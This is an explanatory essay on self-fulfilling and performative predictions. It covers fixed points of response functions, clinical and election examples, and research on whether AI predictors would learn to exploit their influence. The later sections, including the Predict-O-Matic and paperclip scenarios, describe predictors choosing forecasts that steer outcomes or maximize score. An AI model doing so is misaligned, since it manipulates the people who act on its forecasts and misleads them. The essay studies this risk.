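# Self-fulfilling predictions by AI systems: why the predictions that come true must look good, and how that rewards manipulation

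## How a prediction can change what it predicts

A self-fulfilling prediction is one that comes true because somebody made it. Sociologists, economists and philosophers have written about them for about a century, usually using rumours, election polls or price forecasts as examples. Machine-learning researchers began studying them around 2020, because a model in use can influence the people whose behaviour it predicts.

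Bank runs are the standard example. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, in which so many depositors withdraw their money at once that the bank cannot pay them all. Readers consult the forecast when they decide whether to withdraw. If they trust the system and the newspaper prints a probability of 90 percent, many of them will withdraw, and a run becomes likely. If it prints 10 percent, most of them will leave their money in the bank, which will probably survive. Either forecast can turn out to be accurate, even if the bank's loans and reserves are the same in both cases.

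Suppose an AI system looks for forecasts that will stay correct after publication, and people act to prevent any future that looks catastrophic to them. One worry is that the forecasts that stay correct will mostly describe futures that look acceptable to readers, even if they are not good, so that rewarding accuracy also rewards manipulation.

### Response functions and fixed points

A *predictor* is an AI system whose only action is to output a forecast, usually a probability. Older texts call it an oracle. A prediction is *performative* if publishing it changes the probability of what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) explains that the word comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence that does something instead of describing something, as when someone apologizes by saying "I apologize."

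The predictor publishes a probability p, and the true probability of the outcome once p is public is f(p), where f is called the *response function*. "True probability" needs some care, because a bank run either happens or does not. One can read f(p) as the share of banks that would suffer a run, among many banks in the same position with the same forecast in the newspaper. Oesterheld and colleagues mostly read it as the belief that a highly capable forecaster would hold, given that the forecast is p. f averages over anything that forecaster is unsure of, such as how many people will read the newspaper that day.

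A *fixed point* is a prediction that is still correct after publication, so that f(p) = p. If the paper prints 0.3 and the true probability becomes 0.5, then 0.3 is not a fixed point.

A *self-fulfilling prediction* is a fixed point that holds because somebody made the prediction, where another prediction would have led to another outcome. Not every fixed point is self-fulfilling. A forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow is correct, but the sun would have risen whatever anyone predicted. Here f is flat, meaning that it has the same value for every p, and that value is its only fixed point. The sociologist Merton (1948) made the same point in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, noting that predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. Oesterheld and colleagues use the two terms as synonyms, which does not affect their mathematics but would make the sunrise forecast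 self-fulfilling.

Whether a prediction fulfilled itself depends on what would have happened if it had not been made. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) applies this test to a teacher who believes that a pupil is gifted, teaches the pupil accordingly and sees excellent results. Those results alone don't show whether the belief fulfilled itself. It did if the pupil would have done poorly under a teacher who expected little, but if the pupil would have excelled anyway, the belief merely reflected the pupil's talent.

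A *self-defeating prediction* is one whose publication makes it false, such as a warning that people heed. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, takes an example from the philosopher Roger Buck. An agricultural economist predicts an oversupply of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. So many growers believe the forecast and use their land for something else that the oversupply never happens.

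Harel distrusts counterfactual tests because nobody can observe what would have happened if the economist had kept quiet. He proposes comparing a theory's record before people believed it with its record afterwards. This is a practical way to detect the effect, but it does not fully remove the difficulty. Harel's own definition also requires that people's reaction be causally sufficient for the change, and a before-and-after comparison alone cannot establish that.

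Writers on AI safety also use "self-fulfilling" for the hypothesis that training a language model on text about misbehaving AI makes the model more likely to misbehave. That hypothesis is about how human writing affects a model, which is a separate question from how a model's forecasts affect the people who read them.

### From Merton to performative prediction

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023), he reasoned that any forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that would alter the outcome.

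Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" twenty years later and illustrated it with a parable set in 1932. The Last National Bank is flourishing until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Anxious depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queues alarm other depositors, and the bank collapses, although it was solvent when the rumour began. For Merton, the prophecy starts as "a false definition of the situation", which leads people to behave in ways that make it true. He mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

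The requirement that the belief start out false can be hard to apply. Biggs gives the example of police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. There may be no answer to whether the crowd was peaceable at the outset, but one can still ask whether it would have dispersed if the police had shown restraint. Biggs therefore speaks of beliefs that are false *or arbitrary*. This also suits forecasts better, because before the newspaper prints anything, there may be no settled fact about whether the depositors will run. He also adds the condition that at least some of the people involved must mistake the causal order and think that their belief simply followed reality. British drivers keep to the left because they expect others to, but Biggs does not count this because they know that is the reason. The equation f(p) = p has no such condition, so a forecast can satisfy it and be self-fulfilling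 even if every reader understands the mechanism.

Morgenstern's doubt that a public forecast could be right if people react to it remained. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, addressed it for market prices. Herbert Simon did so in the same year for elections, where a published poll can produce a bandwagon for the leading candidate or sympathy for the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which has no influence on events, from a public one, which can alter them. They assumed that the forecaster could make a correct private prediction and asked whether there was also a public one that would come true after everybody had reacted to it. They and Simon concluded that there was, provided that the outcome stays within bounds and varies continuously with the forecast.

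For decades this remained a result in economics, while machine learning researchers assumed that predictions don't affect the source of the data. Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2020 and named the new setting *performative prediction*. Kehrenberg and colleagues date the field from that 2020 paper. The field typically studies a model that makes a separate prediction for each of many people. For example, a bank's model may assign a loan applicant a high risk of default. The bank then charges the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In this setting, the counterpart of a fixed point is a *performatively stable* model, which no other model would outperform on the data that arise while the stable model is in use.

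### When a correct prediction exists

The 1954 proofs rely on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For a single probability, the theorem implies that f has at least one fixed point if it is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the true probability jump. A graph of f shows why. The graph is a square with the forecast along the bottom and the true probability up the side, both running from 0 to 1, and the two are equal on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The curve of f starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge, because no probability is less than 0, and ends on or below it at the right edge, because no probability is more than 1. Since the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and that point is a fixed point.

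When one public forecast fails because people react to it, a different forecast may still be correct. In Buck's example of the wheat growers, let p be the published probability of an oversupply, and suppose the true probability is f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p (the numbers are invented), so that a stronger warning leads more growers to plant something else. Without a warning, the probability is 0.8. If an economist publishes 0.8, the growers react and the true probability drops to 0.32. If the economist instead publishes 0.5, their reaction brings the true probability to exactly 0.5, and the forecast is correct. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that in most cases of self-defeating public predictions, at least one correct prediction exists in principle.

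Under a stronger condition, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that f has exactly one fixed point. The condition is that, for some number L below 1, two forecasts a distance d apart always lead to true probabilities at most L × d apart. There cannot be two fixed points, because f would leave both where they are and the distance between them would not shrink. For the wheat growers, L is 0.6.

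Damping also lets a forecaster find the fixed point by publishing a forecast, observing how often the outcome occurs, publishing that frequency as the next forecast, and repeating. Starting from 0.8, the economist would publish 0.32, then 0.61, 0.44 and 0.54, approaching 0.5 with each error 0.6 times the size of the last. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a corresponding theorem from 2020 for trained models. If developers keep retraining a model on the data that its last version brought about, the models converge to a single stable one, as long as the data shift little enough when the model changes. How small the shift must be depends on the shape of the loss function, the formula that measures the model's errors.

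Harel doubts that the continuity condition holds in the cases that social scientists care about. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share of the vote can take only eleven values. Newspapers and their readers round 42.8752 percent to 43. Shoppers treat a price of $39.99 quite differently from $40. The point about small electorates has less force when the forecast is a probability, because a candidate's chance of winning can change smoothly even where the vote count can't. Thresholds are a more serious problem. For example, a central bank might rescue a weak bank whenever the published risk of a run reaches 0.5, so that the actual risk f(p) is 0.8 when the published risk p is below 0.5 and 0.1 otherwise. No forecast is then correct, because any forecast of 0.5 or more triggers the rescue and lowers the risk to 0.1, while any lower forecast leaves the risk at 0.8.

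In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) gets around such jumps by letting the predictor pick its forecast at random and requiring only that forecasts match outcomes on average, both overall and under a chosen set of statistical tests. In the rescue example, a predictor could publish 0.5 three times out of seven and 0.499 the other four times. Its average forecast would be about 0.5 and runs would follow half the time, although each number on its own is badly wrong. Perdomo also proves that developers can find such predictors efficiently, in many cases as easily as in ordinary machine learning, where predictions don't affect outcomes. The 1954 papers had shown only that correct predictions exist. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that a forecaster using their method to find one would have to know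 the whole response function, including how far the public will believe the forecast.

Correct public predictions are common when responses to them are smooth, but they are not guaranteed to exist in general. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

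### Three correct forecasts of one bank run

Brouwer's theorem promises at least one fixed point, and there may be several. Oesterheld and colleagues give their newspaper the following response function for the probability of a run:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The product of the three brackets is zero only when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so these are the only fixed points. Any other forecast the paper prints is wrong. If it prints 0.3, the product is 0.2 × (−0.3) × (−0.6) = 0.036, and the true probability is 0.3 − 0.054 = 0.246, a little lower than the forecast. If it prints 0.8, the product is 0.7 × 0.2 × (−0.1) = −0.014, and the true probability is 0.8 + 0.021 = 0.821, a little higher than the forecast.

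The curve of f rises over almost the whole range, from 0.081 at a forecast of 0 to 0.946 at a forecast of 1. Biggs describes the feedback behind such a curve, in which each depositor who withdraws makes the remaining ones more likely to believe that the bank is insolvent. Palacio-Vera separates "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a run are trackers. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect a jam are hermits, so a forecast of congestion tends to keep them away and turn out false. He derives that if everyone in a group is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction is possible even where a correct private one is not. The forecaster may be unable to tell what depositors would do without a public prediction, but can still be right by publishing one, because they will then do what it predicts.

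All three fixed points pass the counterfactual test, the reassuring 0.1 as much as the alarming 0.9, because a different forecast would have led to a different probability.

They differ in what happens after a small error. Close to a fixed point, f multiplies the error by the slope of its curve at that point. The slope at any p is −0.035 + 4.8p − 4.5p², which comes to 0.4 at 0.1, 1.225 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9. Suppose that the paper covers a succession of similar banks, that its readers react in the same way each time, and that it always prints the last true probability as its next forecast. An error of 0.01 near 0.1 then shrinks to about 0.004 and next to 0.0016. Near 0.9 it shrinks too, more slowly. Near 0.6 it grows to about 0.012 and then 0.015, and it keeps growing until the forecast is far away. (The slope exceeds 1 everywhere between 0.3 and about 0.77, which is why Banach's theorem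 does not apply and three fixed points can coexist.)

Two opening forecasts on either side of 0.6 show the result:

| Forecast | Start at 0.55 | Start at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 round | 0.538 | 0.660 |
| After 5 rounds | 0.454 | 0.721 |
| After 10 rounds | 0.223 | 0.827 |
| After 14 rounds | 0.109 | 0.881 |

Any opening forecast below 0.6 eventually leads to 0.1, and any above 0.6 leads to 0.9. Only an opening forecast of exactly 0.6 stays there. Oesterheld and colleagues see some safety in this kind of procedure, because the fixed point it reaches depends on where it happens to start, not on a goal the predictor is pursuing. But this does little to help the depositors, since an innocent first guess of 0.65 ends with the same 90% chance of a run as a malicious forecast of 0.9.

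An audit of the newspaper's accuracy would not reveal the problem either. If the newspaper prints 0.9, bank runs follow nine times out of ten, so an auditor would find the forecast correct. Merton remarked that the prophet will cite the course of events as proof of having been right. Perdomo shows that this can be weak proof, because predictions can match the outcomes perfectly while explaining none of the variation in them. Requiring a correct prediction rules out 0.3 and 0.8 in the bank example, but leaves 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The choice among those three has to depend on something other than accuracy, such as where the forecasting started or how the scoring formula ranks equally correct answers.

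## Evidence that published predictions change outcomes

The newspaper, its bank and their response function are invented. Measuring how strongly real people respond to forecasts is difficult, because a prediction that comes true may have been accurate without influencing the outcome. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) writes the probability of an outcome as p*(x, ŷ), where x describes the case and ŷ is the prediction made about it. To detect influence, researchers have to vary ŷ while keeping x the same, and the cleanest way is to assign predictions at random.

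In an experiment by Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson in the 1960s, elementary school pupils took an intelligence test that their teachers believed could identify children who were about to "bloom". The researchers then gave the teachers the names of about 20 percent of the pupils, which they had actually picked at random. Eight months later, those pupils' IQ scores had risen significantly more than their classmates'. Only the teachers' expectations differed systematically between the two groups, so the prediction itself probably caused the difference. King and Mertens (2023) use this experiment as their main example in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, but they also cite later research that warns against overstating the size of such effects.

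### A fixed prediction that became more accurate

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested whether an AI prediction can have this kind of influence. They ran four online studies with 1,305 people, using a task based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Participants can take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A contains $1. An AI system has supposedly already predicted their choice, and Box B contains $3 if it predicted "only Box B" and nothing if it predicted "both boxes". Participants know this rule but not the prediction, and they know their choice can't change what is in the box.

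Taking both boxes therefore always pays $1 more, either $4 instead of $3 or $1 instead of nothing. When a random device decided what went into Box B, 26 percent of participants in the first study and 15 percent in the second gave up the extra dollar by taking only Box B. When the researchers attributed the decision to an AI system, 41 percent gave it up in the first study and 42 to 45 percent in the second. Across both studies, the AI label multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). The researchers had not told participants how accurate the AI was, and it made no real predictions.

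Some participants may have reasoned that if they took only Box B, the AI would have foreseen this and the box would be full. For someone who reasons this way and thinks the AI is right with probability p, taking only Box B is worth 3p dollars on average and taking both is worth 1 + 3(1 − p), so one box is better only if p is above two-thirds. But participants in the second study estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62 percent on average, and those who took one box gave similar estimates to those who took both, so trust in the AI's accuracy can't be the whole explanation. Naito and Shirado suggest that people also differ in how far they treat their own choice as a sign of what the AI predicted. Some participants explained that they had tried to do the opposite of what the AI would expect.

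In these two studies, nobody saw a prediction before choosing. The fourth study comes closer to testing a published forecast. Its 201 participants played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. Regardless of what they did, it always predicted "only Box B" for 100 of them and "both boxes" for the other 101. The predictions matched 50.7 percent of choices in the first round, which is about chance, and 59.2 percent in the fifth, although the AI was still making the same predictions.

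This increase came from the group given the prediction "both boxes". The share of that group who took only Box B fell to 30.6 percent by the last round, so about 69 percent did what the AI predicted. In the other group, that share hardly changed, and the prediction was still right only about half the time. Participants' average estimate of the AI's accuracy stayed near 57.6 percent, but estimates rose by about one point per round in the "both boxes" group and fell by slightly more than that in the other.

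Naito and Shirado interpret the result as a self-fulfilling prophecy, but participants may just have learned from their payments. In the "both boxes" group, Box B was always empty, so people earned nothing if they took it alone and $1 if they took both. In the other group, people who took only Box B earned $3 every time and had less reason to switch. No group faced the same series of empty boxes without an AI prediction, so the study can't separate the two explanations. Either way, a program with no foresight became more accurate because its predictions changed the conditions under which people chose. This is good evidence about predictions that determine what people receive, such as credit scores, but weaker evidence about forecasts that people only read.

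### A clinical model that stays accurate while patients do worse

Hospitals use statistical models to predict how patients will fare, and doctors may choose treatments based on those predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Experts advise it to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and decides to treat only the patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

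Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive for six months. Without it, 55 and 20 survive. Before the centre used the model, it treated everyone, and 100 of the 200 patients survived. With the model, it treats only the slow group, and 80 survive (60 + 20), which is 20 fewer than before.

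Researchers usually judge such a model by its *discrimination*, or how well it separates patients who will survive from those who won't. The standard measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In this example, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 after the model comes into use. The model gave the fast group the worse prediction, and that group does even worse without treatment, so the two groups become easier to tell apart.

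The same model would have helped if the centre had previously treated nobody:

| Policy before the model | Survivors before | Survivors with the model | AUC before | AUC with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 100 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Treat no one | 75 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

With the model in use, the patient records in the two cases are identical, so an auditor who saw only those records would find the same accuracy in both. Yet the model caused 20 deaths in one case and prevented five in the other. To tell the cases apart, the auditor would need to know what the doctors did before the model was in use.

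van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. If the treatment helps every group and doctors reserve it for patients with good predicted outcomes, the AUC after deployment will be at least as high as before. This holds whether the model helps or harms patients. Their simulations show that harmful models can gain more than 0.1 in AUC without extreme treatment effects. The theorem assumes that the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic and that doctors previously treated either everyone or nobody. It shows that the problem can arise under ordinary conditions, but it does not show how often it does so in hospitals, because the paper contains no patient data.

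Checking calibration would catch the harmful case. A model is *calibrated* if, among patients whose predicted survival is 40 percent, about 40 percent survive. The centre's model learned from patients who all received radiotherapy, so it still predicts 40 percent for the fast group, of whom only 20 percent now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination. They also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, deploying it can't have changed any group's outcomes. Either no group's treatment changed, or the changes made no difference to the groups affected.

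Retraining the model on the new records would remove the warning sign, because the model would then predict 20 percent survival for the fast group, the centre would withhold treatment, and 20 percent would survive. Suppose the centre treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50 percent. The response function for the fast group is then f(p) = 0.4 when p is above 0.5 and 0.2 otherwise, and its only fixed point is 0.2. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* raises this concern about AI systems that learn from the results of their own decisions, and suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* adds that a rigid cut-off can keep doctors from noticing progress. Its example is a rule that denies ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival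 below 10 percent. If ECMO improves, nobody will see that these patients could now survive with it.

A useful prediction can also look inaccurate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a model that identifies patients likely to return to hospital soon after discharge. If the hospital gives those patients extra care and they stay well, the predictions turn out false because the hospital acted on them. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might stop using it.

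### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

Doctors' predictions about comatose patients have long raised the concern that they may be self-fulfilling. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* examined the records of patients whose brains had been deprived of oxygen. It found that doctors ended life support for most to nearly all patients with a poor or very likely poor prognosis, and that almost all deaths from brain injury followed such a decision. A death after life support is withdrawn matches the prognosis even if the patient could have recovered.

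Testing the predictions without this problem requires following patients whose doctors kept them on life support. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* followed 101 patients in eight German hospitals who were still comatose 72 hours after cardiac arrest. Their doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. After a year, 67.3 percent had died or had a poor outcome in terms of disability. Single warning signs, such as missing reflexes or an abnormal brain recording, appeared in some patients who recovered well, but none of those patients had shown two or more of these signs in the first 14 days.

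This suggests that many poor prognoses would have come true even if doctors had continued treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prediction *operative* if it changes only how an outcome comes about, and *transformative* if it changes the outcome itself. Ending life support for a patient who would have died anyway makes the prediction operative. The German result is still uncertain because only about 33 patients recovered well. Even with no false alarms among them, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9 percent. Patients whose doctors continue treatment may also differ from those whose doctors stop.

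### Why a good record is weak evidence

An accuracy check compares a prediction with what happened after people acted on it. Judging whether the prediction helped also requires knowing what would have happened without it. King and Mertens explain that people rarely investigate this because a self-fulfilling prediction comes true and so draws no attention, however poor the reasoning behind it, whereas a false prediction prompts people to look for mistakes.

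In one illustration, three police captains receive daily forecasts of where crime will be high, but a software bug has made the forecasts essentially random. The first captain sends more officers to the predicted areas, where they record more crime than they otherwise would. The forecasts seem to work, so this captain has no reason to suspect the software. The second rotates officers through the predicted areas without increasing patrols, and soon sees that the forecasts are worthless. The third keeps officers away from those areas to reduce their stress. Little crime is recorded there, so this captain also learns that something is wrong.

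The first captain's patrols may have changed only how much crime the police recorded, not how much people committed. King and Mertens distinguish influence on how an event is recorded from influence on the event itself. A teacher who expects a pupil to succeed may teach the pupil better or just grade the pupil's essays more generously. Either can make the prediction come true if success means a high grade. So a forecaster whose score depends on official figures can appear accurate because its forecast changed the figures, even if the events stayed the same.

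Controlled comparisons can reveal both kinds of influence. For clinical models, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that give the model to a randomly chosen group of caregivers and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. King and Mertens point out that people often need to use predictions before such studies are feasible. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen argue in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (2025) that systems whose predictions influence events place new responsibilities on their developers, deployers and regulators. They say that algorithmic fairness researchers have studied bias and discrimination at length but have paid little attention to the ethics of such influence.

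### Prediction markets and election forecasts

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, such as $1, if an event happens. Readers usually take a price of 80 cents to mean an 80 percent chance. Nechepurenko (2026) argues in *Price as Focal Point* that these prices can influence the events they forecast. A donor may privately doubt that a candidate can win, but a low public price shows that other people share the doubt. The price can become a *focal point*, an obvious reference for people who want to coordinate without a prior agreement. Several donors might stop giving at the same time because each expects the others to stop.

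Nechepurenko asks whether ∂O/∂p, the rate at which an outcome O changes with the price p, differs from zero. A positive value means the forecast tends to fulfil itself, and a negative value means it tends to defeat itself. His preprint mainly reinterprets other researchers' data and does not estimate ∂O/∂p.

Nechepurenko's main political example is Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 US presidential race. On the prediction market Polymarket, the probability that Biden would withdraw was about 19 percent before his debate with Donald Trump on 27 June and roughly 50 percent the next day. Biden left the race in July. Donors, journalists and party officials could see the price, but they had also seen the debate. Nechepurenko concedes that it's impossible to tell from the evidence whether the market hastened the withdrawal.

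Failed forecasts are equally hard to interpret. Betting markets gave Remain a chance of about 75 percent on the day of the Brexit referendum in 2016, and major forecasts gave Hillary Clinton 84 to 90 percent in October of that year. Both lost. The high probabilities may have made supporters complacent or motivated opponents, but the forecasts may also just have been wrong. According to Nechepurenko, a 2014 paper by David Rothschild and Neil Malhotra found that the effects of public forecasts are mixed, depend on context and are often overstated. Nechepurenko expects market prices to affect donors, officials and journalists much more than ordinary voters.

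Nechepurenko considers the evidence from finance the strongest. In April 2024, after an unexpectedly high inflation figure, the market-implied probability that the US Federal Reserve would cut interest rates in June fell from roughly 50 percent to 19.4 percent in a day. Traders and companies use such probabilities to set prices and hedge against risk. This shows that people act on forecasts, but it does not show that the forecast changed the Federal Reserve's decision, the event it predicted. Nechepurenko also says that these shifts did not determine policy.

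He also proposes a Signal Credibility Index to predict which price movements will change people's behaviour. It multiplies three terms:

SCI = VR × (1 − TS) × (1 − HHI)

The variance ratio (VR) is above 1 when short-term price movements tend to continue and below 1 when they tend to reverse. TS is close to 1 when buying and selling are balanced and close to 0 when nearly all trades go one way. HHI measures how much a few traders dominate. The index is therefore highest when a price movement continues, most trading goes in one direction and many people take part.

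Nechepurenko estimates it at 0.68 after the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024. The price of a contract on a Trump victory rose by 11 percentage points, and the full increase remained four hours later. The June debate caused a similar jump, but only two points remained after four hours. His estimate for the debate is 0.15. He concludes that the assassination attempt produced a much stronger signal for donors and the media to coordinate around.

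This conclusion remains a conjecture. Nechepurenko based the estimates partly on verbal descriptions in another paper and had no direct figures for HHI. He says that prices affect behaviour only when the index exceeds some threshold, but he doesn't specify the threshold. He also has no data on how donors or journalists responded. One-sided trading raises the index, but he acknowledges that it can also be a sign of manipulation in a market with few traders.

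He has better evidence that a forecast can be influential without being accurate. He cites a study by Joshua Clinton and Taeyoung Huang of more than 2,500 markets during the 2024 election. The study counted a market as accurate if it predicted the outcome better than chance. By that measure, 93 percent of markets on PredictIt were accurate, compared with 78 percent on Kalshi and 67 percent on Polymarket, the most visible of the three. The ranking doesn't show that markets forecast poorly in general. When Rajiv Sethi and colleagues tested whether a trader who believed a forecast and bet accordingly would make money, markets did better than statistical models based on polls.

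### Trust in AI forecasts

In some of these studies, the researchers tried to influence people. Rosenthal and Jacobson deliberately misled the teachers, and Naito and Shirado, in one version of their second study, instructed a chatbot to make participants feel that it could predict them, although talking to it made no significant difference to their choices. But the program in the fourth study only repeated the same answer, the clinical model applied a fixed formula, and a market price has no aims, though individual traders may. The evidence shows that predictions can change outcomes even when the predictor isn't seeking influence, but it doesn't show that a predictor trained for accuracy would learn to exploit this.

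An AI forecast has to seem credible to influence people in this way, but it doesn't have to be accurate. King and Mertens list several reasons people rely on a prediction, including the forecaster's reputation, other people's reliance on it, and a lack of alternatives. Since 2011, many US cities have adopted software that predicts where crime will occur. Nechepurenko reports that financial data services show market-implied probabilities on dashboards, that AI tools increasingly summarize these dashboards, and that automated trading systems use such prices as inputs. If many systems use the same price, they may react the same way at nearly the same time, leaving people less time to correct a mistaken forecast. He calls his strongest claims about this speculative.

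Naito and Shirado's third study compared trust in AI with trust in human experts. Its 303 participants imagined three situations, such as deciding whether to accept an interview with a second company after a first one had predicted whether they would. They gave up the available benefit in 10.6 percent of cases without a prediction, 26.7 percent with an AI prediction and 36.6 percent with a human expert's prediction. These choices were hypothetical, so they show less about behaviour than the studies with real money.

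In an exploratory analysis of the first two studies, participants with higher AI literacy were more likely to give up the guaranteed dollar, so knowing more about AI did not seem to protect them. Naito and Shirado suggest that an AI system with a proven record could have a stronger effect than their sham predictor. Their experiments did not test this, because none included an AI system that made real forecasts.

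## Whether a trained predictor would take account of its own influence

The program in Naito and Shirado's fourth study changed people's choices by repeating one answer, although it had no representation of that effect. The worry about manipulation is about predictors whose forecasts depend on the effects those forecasts will have. Whether a predictor works this way depends on how its developers train it, and the usual training data don't determine the outcome.

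### What historical data leave open

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers a language model that has learned to predict text from the past. Its own predictions never influenced that text, so training did not reward it for taking its influence into account. Training did not penalize this either, because the data contain no case in which a prediction should have influenced the world but did not. How the model behaves once people act on its forecasts depends on how it *generalizes*, meaning how it extends what it has learned to situations that its training did not include.

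The bank example shows how tests on old records can fail to distinguish two very different predictors. Suppose a developer trains both on records of banks whose depositors never saw an AI forecast, and 30 percent of those banks suffered a run (an invented figure). One predictor estimates how often such banks suffer runs. The other looks for a forecast that would still be correct after publication. Because no forecast influenced these depositors, the response function is flat at 0.3, so both predictors output 0.3 and get identical scores. Then the newspaper starts printing their forecasts, and depositors respond according to the curve with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The first predictor still outputs 0.3, and the true probability of a run drops to 0.246. The second outputs 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9.

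In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein call a predictor *consequence-blind* if it never takes account of what its own predictions cause. They consider this the safest kind of predictor, but they think it is unlikely to arise by default and know of no training process that would make it more likely.

Hudson and Treutlein are more hopeful that a predictor trained on historical data might learn to report its honest estimate rather than calculate which report will earn the highest expected score. Both methods produce the same reports on historical data, and honest reporting is simpler because it skips a calculation. The methods can differ when a forecast affects the outcome. If forecasts of 80 percent and 30 percent would each be accurate once made, an honest reporter has no preference between them, whereas a score-maximizer would pick 80 percent because the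 outcome is then less uncertain. They offer no experiment to show that a predictor would learn the simpler method.

Historical text may not be entirely neutral either. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it includes examples of people, and earlier models, reasoning about how the world will react to their predictions. A language model that has learned to imitate this reasoning might apply it to its own predictions. Recent text may also reflect the influence of a close predecessor's forecasts, and this comes close to being evidence about the model's own influence.

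### The Predict-O-Matic and its possible blindness to itself

Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about an AI system that might begin to fulfil its own predictions. John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) quotes an engineer in the story who says that the machine's answer isn't really separate from the observation it expects. If the machine reasoned this way, the probability of the observation given the prediction would be the probability of an event given that same event, which is always one, so any answer would seem to confirm itself.

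Maxwell replied that the machine might have no concept of itself. Its picture of the world could include a device called the Predict-O-Matic, known for accurate forecasts, without treating that device as special. He also argued that the machine cannot take its answer as given while it is still working it out, because the answer is not yet part of its data. He compared this with a stock analyst about to publish a column saying that a share is overvalued and will still be overvalued in a month. The analyst realizes that the column would make investors sell, which would correct the price, and so looks for a column that would remain true after people had read it. Maxwell argued that ordinary prediction does not include this extra step.

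Hubinger objected in the comments that training favours simple models. A predictor with enough data about itself would have to store its decision-making process twice, once to make predictions and once to describe itself in its model of the world, unless it used the same machinery for both. Sharing the machinery would be simpler, and would give the predictor the self-concept that Maxwell thought it would lack. Maxwell answered that a program does not automatically know how it works, just as having a brain doesn't give people an understanding of neuroscience.

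*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which tested how well language models predict their own behaviour, gives Maxwell some support. Even when the models saw the exact evaluation questions, the average correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was only 0.24. When they saw a record of their earlier behaviour instead, it was 0.19, while a different model that read the same record reached 0.28. If the models could use their own machinery as a description of themselves, we would expect them to predict their behaviour better than another model could. But the experiment tested behaviour on evaluations, not the effects of published forecasts, and more capable models might do better.

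Maxwell had offered a prize for an explanation of how his self-unaware machine could still go wrong, and a commenter called Bunthut won it. Suppose the machine has a crude description of the box on the desk, which happens to be the machine itself. According to the description, the box always gives whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks how likely it is that their digital records will survive for a century. The answer depends on how much effort they put into protecting the records, which depends on the forecast they get. A low forecast would make them rely more on paper, and so use more paperclips, so the description implies that the box will give the lowest probability that would fulfil itself. The machine therefore gives that number, which turns out to be correct, and its arbitrary description of the box becomes true because the machine acted on it.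 The machine can do this without simulating itself in detail or knowing its answer in advance, so Maxwell's argument about timing does not rule it out.

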